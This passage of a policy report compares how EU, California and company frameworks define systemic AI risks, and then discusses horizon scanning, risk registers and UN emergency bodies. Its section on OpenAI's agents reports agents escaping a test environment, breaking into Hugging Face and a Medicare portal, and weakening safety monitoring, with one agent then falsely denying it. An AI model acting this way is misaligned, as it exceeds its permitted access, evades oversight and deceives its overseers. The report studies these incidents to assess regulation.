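- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

### The search for other risks

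Signatories also have to look for systemic risks that aren't on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, sets out the procedure. A developer first lists risks that its model could pose to health, safety, security, rights or society. It then analyses the nature and sources of each one and decides which are systemic. The code gives six "contributing characteristics" to consider:

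| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows as models become more capable, or emerges only in the most capable ones |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows as more people use the model |
| High velocity | Harm can occur quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The damage is permanent or takes extraordinary effort to repair |
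| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm |

Speed, cascades and irreversibility are also on Stauffer and colleagues' list. The International Health Regulations make an outbreak reportable if it meets any two of four criteria. The code sets no minimum number, so the developer has to weigh the characteristics itself.

Suppose a developer worries that people will become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. The code mentions public mental health as an example, and the risk clearly grows with the number of users. But the harm would build up slowly, it might be reversible, and people have become attached to much weaker chatbots. The developer could reasonably conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and leave it out, even if hundreds of millions of people use the product.

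The risk assessment covers only risks that have been identified. For each one, the developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm and test the model, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable. The standard is stricter for the named risks. For each of those, the developer must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't yet reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

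### Training compute as a proxy

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. California uses 10^26, ten times as many. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Three imaginary models show the effect of the thresholds:

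| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Above EU threshold | Above California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A developer can do this calculation before training begins, without anyone having to agree on what the model might do wrong. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that the EU threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, most of them no longer among the most advanced.

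The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and that number falls by two-thirds every year. The capability would take 4 × 10^25 operations next year, below California's threshold, and about 4 × 10^24 in three years, below the EU's as well.

The Commission can correct for this by changing the threshold or by designating a model that falls below it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the size of the model and the quality of its data. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed combining tests of what a model can do with tests of how safely it behaves. But even a perfect threshold would determine only which developers have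 duties, not what they should look for.

### California's closed list

California's law, known as SB 53, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

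- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A company can tell fairly easily which dangers it has to assess, but the list of named dangers leaves out harm that builds up over many small incidents. It also seems to leave out a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, because a person is then overseeing it.

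From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer. The review does not cover the list of dangers, so that list can go out of date even if the definitions are updated. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

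### The companies' own frameworks

The leading developers wrote their own safety frameworks before these laws existed and have revised them several times. The versions in force in late 2025 covered different dangers:

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons; nuclear ones under study | Threshold | Thresholds |
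| Cyberattacks | Thresholds | Threshold | Under study |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Threshold | No threshold |

OpenAI used general criteria to choose the dangers on its list. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set thresholds for a danger only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

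These criteria are a sensible way to set priorities, but requiring a danger to be measurable is a problem for unforeseen hazards, because nobody has a test for a danger that people have only just noticed. OpenAI partly dealt with this by keeping a second list of dangers to study, including models that undermine safeguards or copy themselves.

Which risks make the list depends heavily on who applies the criteria, as the treatment of manipulation shows. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list in April 2025 and said other policies would cover it. The European code named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in July, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September. Google may have acted for its own reasons, but the timing is consistent with companies paying attention when a regulator names a danger.

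### Enforcement in late 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. On 11 September, after news of several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

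The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The code's lead drafters had endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow the latest developments in AI and consider what they meant for its work. This matters most for the open-ended duty, because officials can notice that a developer has missed a risk only if they have thought of it themselves.

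In 2027, California's emergency office will publish its first summary of reported incidents. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the watchdog group Midas Project has accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's enforcement choices to affect AI policy in the rest of the United States and abroad.

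### Whether developers look beyond the list

There is little public evidence about whether the duty to search for other risks has worked. Signatories send their full assessments to the AI Office but must publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Officials also appear to have published no decision on whether a developer had searched well enough.

Researchers have found more candidates. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviewed the academic literature and identified 13 categories, ranging from control and security to effects on democracy. Some overlap with the code's four named risks, and the review didn't assess how plausible any of them were, so the code did not necessarily miss nine serious dangers. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer that begins with a broad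 review of possible risks but ends with four key ones. If real developers do the same, the open-ended search will add little to the list.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. Neither is one of the four named risks. OpenAI made this change ten months before the AI Office could enforce anything and after a lawsuit over a user's death, so it is better evidence that companies respond to harm than that they anticipate it.

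### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

OpenAI then reviewed its agents' earlier activity and discovered another break-in. An agent working on a health research task had gained access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found out in mid-August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days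 after the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays within the Australian government.

California's list of dangers already included cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control, which describes these incidents well. Yet Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't apply. Developers have to report an incident within 15 days, but only if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law therefore required too much harm before anyone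 had to report the listed behaviour. The law's main sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The European code would have covered the behaviour under both loss of control and cyber offence. It also gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to European authorities once it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took nearly four weeks to inform Australia, but the deadline doesn't apply to informing the victim, and OpenAI could argue that a breach with minor effects wasn't serious.

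OpenAI would almost certainly have met both thresholds for computing power, so it already had to publish a framework and assess its models. Those duties did not prevent the incidents. The EU's general characteristics might have drawn attention to how fast an agent can act, but the named risks already covered the danger.

Later incidents show how much reporting can depend on the developer's judgement. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be benign. If so, California's law might not require a report, because deception must be reported only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

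### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first and would not reveal their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

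This is a harder test, because the models hadn't attacked anyone or escaped. The danger is that someone will use the knowledge, and deleting the models wouldn't remove it. The rules would treat the two events differently:

| Rule | Agents' break-ins | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| California's list | Names the behaviour, but the harm was too small to report | Probably doesn't cover attacks that people carry out with the knowledge |
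| EU's named risks | Loss of control and cyber offence | Cyber offence, if it includes flaws in mathematics as well as software |
| Computing thresholds | Almost certainly apply to the developer, but identify no danger | Almost certainly apply to the developer, but identify no danger |
| EU's general characteristics | Fit, but add little to the named risks | Fit well |

A weakness in widely used cryptography could affect banks, hospitals and governments at once, and a few people could exploit it. The harm would also be hard to reverse, since someone who had stored encrypted messages might be able to read them later. So a developer that already suspected this danger would have had good reason to classify it as systemic. But the characteristics wouldn't have led it to look for flaws in mathematics.

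The EU's code asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's development, but a full assessment is due only before they put the model on the market. These models had not been released, and no serious incident had occurred. California requires large developers to send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but only for risks that fit its list. The two companies informed the government early, but none of these rules clearly required them to.

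### Vague duties and outdated lists

General criteria have critics on both sides. In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), the legal scholar Samuel Carey argues that the AI Act builds the uncertainty about systemic risk into the law as a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" instead of resolving it. When the final code came out, a group of European lawmakers objected that it narrowed the Act, while an industry association called it overly prescriptive, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

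A vague duty is also easier to neglect. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion suspects an unlisted risk. Assessing it would cost €2 million and delay a product launch, which would cost another €100 million. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million. On money alone, the company gains by ignoring the risk unless it expects at least a 34% chance of the full fine (102 ÷ 300). Officials could easily see that an assessment of a listed risk was missing, but for an unlisted risk they would have to show that the company should have identified it.

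Independent evaluators could make this harder to get away with, and the code generally requires developers to use them. But a developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is similar to one already found safe. Evaluators would also need permission to investigate risks the developer hadn't chosen.

Lists are easier to enforce, but legislators have to keep them up to date. Neither of the 2026 events involved a danger wholly outside the EU's list, so they are weak evidence that open-ended duties are necessary. They are stronger evidence for changing what developers have to report. A duty to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access or gets around its developer's controls would have covered the break-ins, regardless of the damage. It wouldn't have covered the discoveries in cryptography, which would require a separate duty to disclose dangerous findings from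 unreleased models.

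## Horizon scanning and bodies with an open mandate

A broad rule helps against a new hazard only if someone notices the hazard and someone has the job of acting on it. Scientists and governments look for hazards through horizon scans and risk registers. Reformers have also proposed bodies that would respond to any large shock, whatever its cause.

### How a horizon scan works

A horizon scan is an organised search for developments that could matter a great deal but that few people are following. One of the best-documented is an annual scan for wildlife conservation, which the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland and his colleagues began in 2009. Each scan picks 15 topics. According to *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019*, these could have major good or bad effects on biodiversity, but conservationists know little about them. A topic therefore qualifies by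 these two characteristics and doesn't have to fit an existing list of threats.

The participants, usually about 25 scientists and advisers, use a version of the Delphi method, which combines expert judgements over several rounds:

1. Each participant asks colleagues for ideas and submits a few short summaries.
2. Everyone privately scores every topic for novelty and likely importance.
3. The organisers keep the highest-ranked topics and ask people who didn't propose them to check the evidence.
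4. The group discusses the remaining topics, and everyone privately scores them again.

The organisers turn the scores into ranks because people use scales differently. In this invented example, three people score three topics out of 1,000:

| Topic | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 510 | 600 | 687 | 2.0 |
| B | 400 | 530 | 640 | 523 | 1.3 |
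| C | 100 | 500 | 620 | 407 | 2.7 |

Topic A has the highest average score only because Ana uses the whole scale. Ben and Chloe both prefer B, so B comes first when the organisers use ranks instead. However, a topic that only one person understands will usually lose under ranking, and some of the most novel hazards may be such topics.

### The first scan after ten years

*Ten Years On* reviewed the 15 topics from 2009 and assessed how each had developed in the scientific literature and the news. Five topics, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

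Eleven of the 15 topics had at least moderate effects, which is a good result for a list of things few people were watching. But 15 topics are too few for a precise success rate. A third of these topics became prominent, but the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

The organisers were also judging their own work, partly by how much attention the topics later received. They hope that their scans will "help shape research agendas" (*Conservation issues on the horizon*, The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019). If the first scan did, it prompted some of the later research on its topics, and that research isn't independent evidence that the topics were important. A better test would compare the 15 winners with the topics that participants rejected, to see whether the scoring picked topics that did better.

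The review doesn't measure what the scan missed, because it started from the scan's own list. Estimating what share of the important issues the scan caught would require a separate list of the issues that mattered most by 2019. Two wildlife diseases would be candidates for that list. Starting in 2013, a wasting disease killed billions of sea stars along the Pacific coast of North America. That same year, scientists identified a fungus that had nearly wiped out the fire salamanders of the Netherlands. Neither disease was among the scan's 15 topics, although any list that short has to leave out a great deal.

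Even when experts agree that something matters, others may not follow it up. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions considered highly relevant had attracted few review articles in a decade. Many of these questions concerned freshwater ecosystems.

The organisers have nonetheless continued the scan. *A Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues for 2020* (Sutherland, Dias and colleagues, 2019) presented another 15 issues. Researchers can use each new list to test the method again ten years later.

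### Risk registers as forecasts

Governments use national risk registers to rank possible emergencies by likelihood and impact. A register is also a forecast, so people can compare it with what happened. These four cases include three risk assessments and an official earthquake forecast:

| Event | Official assessment beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 2009 | Britain, 2008: 50,000 to 750,000 deaths in a pandemic | 457 recorded deaths in Britain |
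| Icelandic ash cloud, April 2010 | Britain, March 2010: no entry | Much of Europe's airspace closed for about six days |
| Japanese earthquake and tsunami, 2011 | Japan: 99% chance within 30 years of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi | Magnitude 9.0 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Germany, 2012: a new coronavirus kills about 7.5 million Germans, an event expected once in 100 to 1,000 years | A new but far less deadly coronavirus |

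Only the ash cloud was missing from the registers. The other events were listed, but forecasters misjudged their severity. In Japan, the actual earthquake released nearly 180 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.5 earthquake would have, and the tsunami went over sea walls built for smaller waves. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often registers fail.

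The ash cloud also shows how hard it is to score a prediction. The first conservation scan, published a few months before the eruption, included high-latitude volcanoes because its organisers were concerned that melting ice would cause more eruptions. There is no good evidence that melting ice caused this one, so the scan included the right hazard for a reason that probably didn't apply.

A single event is weak evidence of whether a likelihood was right, since an event with a 1% chance will sometimes happen. A whole register is easier to test. If it lists 60 independent risks, each with a 0.5% chance of happening in a year, about three should happen in ten years. If the likelihoods were right, ten or more would happen in only about one decade in 1,000, so that result would strongly suggest that officials had set them too low. This method tests only the risks on the list, so officials also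 need to record the shocks that weren't on it.

The German case shows that a good forecast doesn't ensure preparation. Officials had described a scenario in which a new coronavirus started in Asia and reached Germany through travellers, and the government presented the analysis to parliament. Germany still ran short of masks and protective clothing in early 2020. The American risk register planned in 2025 could also fail to lead to preparation, even if its estimates are good.

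### The Emergency Platform

The Emergency Platform that the UN Secretary-General proposed in 2023 would assign responsibility for organising the response to any global shock. The Secretary-General would decide when to activate it, after consulting the president of the General Assembly, the countries affected and the relevant agencies. The decision would depend on how severe, widespread and complex the shock was, and on whether an existing body could handle it.

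The platform would have no permanent staff. Agencies would lend experts from a list prepared in advance, and the initial costs would come from existing budgets. Governments, companies and other participants would make specific commitments, such as money or policy changes. The platform would operate for a limited period, though the Secretary-General could extend that period.

The proposal is unclear about how quickly the platform would convene. It would authorize the Secretary-General to convene the platform "automatically", but it also requires consultation and a decision. It sets no numerical threshold, so a Secretary-General who feared offending a powerful country could delay, as WHO did with Ebola in 2014.

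The Secretary-General can already do some of this without new authority. In April 2022, António Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance in response to the rising cost of living, and the General Assembly welcomed it the following month. The platform's main advantage would be that people would know before a crisis who would take part and how.

Governments accepted much less than Guterres requested. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked him only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response. The pact's *Action 54(a)* requires him to work within existing authorities, consult governments, and avoid duplicating the work of agencies that already handle emergencies. It does not include the standing authority he had requested.

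Critics had already influenced the drafting. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) predicted that three questions would remain unresolved after the summit: who could activate a platform and how, who would pay, and whether governments would cooperate.

By mid-2025, the UN had set up an internal task team and written a short paper that defined terms and mapped existing arrangements. It planned to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. In 2026, there still appears to be no agreed platform. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tracks progress on this part of the Pact with four indicators. All four measure money, so they would not show whether the UN had agreed on how to respond.

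Funding is also discouraging. Total humanitarian funding fell from $37.1 billion in 2024 to $27.6 billion in 2025, about 61% of what the UN said was needed. Governments owed the UN's regular budget roughly $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the 2026 budget cut some 2,900 posts. But Ponzio and colleagues report growth in narrower programmes. The Pandemic Fund, which helps countries prepare for outbreaks, had awarded $885 million by November 2025, up from $547 million a year earlier.

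Governments are due to review the Pact by September 2028. IISD reports a call for heads of state and government to attend, which would give supporters of the platform another chance to ask for standing authority.

### The American law and the RAND assessment

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 began as a proposal by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters for a permanent committee of federal agencies. Congress instead gave the work to the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, without creating a new agency. The Act requires an assessment every ten years, a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and an exercise to test that strategy.

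The research organisation RAND produced the first assessment for the department in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and artificial intelligence. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

RAND advised the government to fit risk management to the nature of each hazard. A single strategy for asteroids and supervolcanoes, for example, would waste money on one or neglect the other. Astronomers might find an asteroid decades before it hits, early enough for a space agency to deflect it. Nobody knows how to prevent a supervolcanic eruption, so governments have to concentrate on monitoring and on feeding people afterwards.

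"Nature" here includes general properties, such as how much warning people get and whether they can prevent the event, so this need not mean planning hazard by hazard. Klinke and Renn likewise used such properties to choose a strategy for each class of hazard. A government that knew a few of these properties could apply the same reasoning to a hazard that isn't among RAND's six. RAND's assessment is less useful for finding such a hazard, because it covers dangers that people have already named. Ten years is also a long time to wait for an update on a technology like AI.

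### Risks with nobody in charge

The American law assigns responsibility within one government. Rhodes and Kemp's map shows how unevenly countries have assigned it internationally:

| Risk | Arrangements in 2019 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | UN space committee, warning network and mission-planning group | Coping with the effects of an impact |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of observatories and researchers | No global body with a mandate to manage the risk |
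| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions under the biodiversity treaty | No binding rules for most research or use |
| Highly capable AI | Work by companies and outside experts | No direct international law |
| Unknown risks | Early work on foresight | No established way to identify them |

International efforts to prepare for asteroids and volcanoes don't match the danger each poses. Rhodes and Kemp cite estimates that a super-eruption happens about once in 17,000 years, and a globally catastrophic asteroid strike about once in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a UN committee and an organised warning network, while volcanoes lack even a standard international scale of alert levels. (A super-eruption is much larger than the eruptions to which Stauffer and colleagues assign a one-in-six chance per century.) Asteroids may be easier to organise around because space agencies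 already track objects and share data, and could respond to a warning by trying to deflect the asteroid.

A responsible body also needs the means to do its job. The organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention had around 500 staff in 2019, while the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people.

The map is now out of date for AI. Ponzio and colleagues report that the UN has appointed a 40-member scientific panel and created a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel and the Dialogue can inform governments and bring them together, but neither can order a company to stop a dangerous project.

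For unknown risks, Rhodes and Kemp recommend prioritizing general preparedness over trying to identify the danger, since preparations also help against known risks. They still want better foresight, and suggest combining the results of the horizon scans that governments and scientific academies already carry out. They note that health surveillance might detect the effects of a new hazard before anyone knows the cause.

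### Tail risk treaties

Rhodes and Kemp also suggest "tail risk treaties", which are agreements to increase action quickly when early warning signals of catastrophic change appear, especially in the environment. The name refers to the tail of a probability distribution, where rare and extreme outcomes lie. For example, countries could agree now to cut emissions much faster if satellites showed that the West Antarctic ice sheet was losing ice above a certain rate for three years in a row.

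Such a treaty could be easier to negotiate than immediate action. A government that would refuse to spend $100 billion today might promise to spend it if a particular signal appears. If the signal has a 10% chance of appearing, the expected cost of that promise is only $10 billion. The treaty would also save time, since countries would already have agreed on who does what.

Choosing the signal is difficult. If the threshold is too low, countries will pay for false alarms, and if it is too high, the ice sheet may pass the point of no return before the threshold is reached. A government facing a large bill would also have a reason to dispute the measurements or leave the treaty.

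The World Bank tried a similar trigger on a much smaller scale in 2017, when it set up insurance that paid poor countries if an outbreak met fixed conditions. The Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020 killed about 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the insurance paid nothing because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. The trigger prevented arguments about whether to pay, but it didn't release money in time to contain either outbreak.

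These treaties also depend on someone knowing which signal to watch, so they suit known hazards in extreme forms. Countries could use a more general trigger, such as a sharp fall in global harvests. That would cover unforeseen hazards, but only after they had begun to do damage.

### Whether one body can be responsible for everything

Critics of general bodies argue that an organisation responsible for everything will lack the expertise, money and authority it needs when a crisis comes. A body for global catastrophes may wait decades for its first real case, without the yearly practice that specialised agencies get from small events. Politicians will be tempted to cut its budget in the meantime, and specialists may ignore it when it tries to lead them.

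Supporters of the Emergency Platform reasonably argue that it could get the expertise it needs by borrowing volcanologists or virologists from the agencies that employ them. The platform's own job would be to bring people together and settle who does what. This would be most useful for a hazard that belongs to no agency or to several. But agencies would most need their own staff during a global crisis, so the lists of experts would have to include people whose employers had firmly agreed to release them.

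The UN tried something like this in September 2014, about six weeks after WHO declared the Ebola emergency, when the Secretary-General set up a temporary mission to coordinate the response in West Africa. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance credited the mission with raising political support and money, but found it less successful at coordinating the organisations on the ground. The panel advised against using a full UN mission for future health emergencies. This supports the critics where a specialised agency already exists, since strengthening that agency may work better than putting a new body above it. It is weaker evidence about a hazard like a super-eruption, which has no such agency.

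Money is easier to arrange in advance than authority. Governments could put money into a reserve that the Secretary-General may spend as soon as a platform opens, though they currently don't pay all their regular dues. Authority is harder to arrange because the proposed platform would respect national sovereignty and leave each agency answerable to its own governing body. In a volcanic winter, for example, the platform could ask a country to share its food reserves but couldn't force it to.
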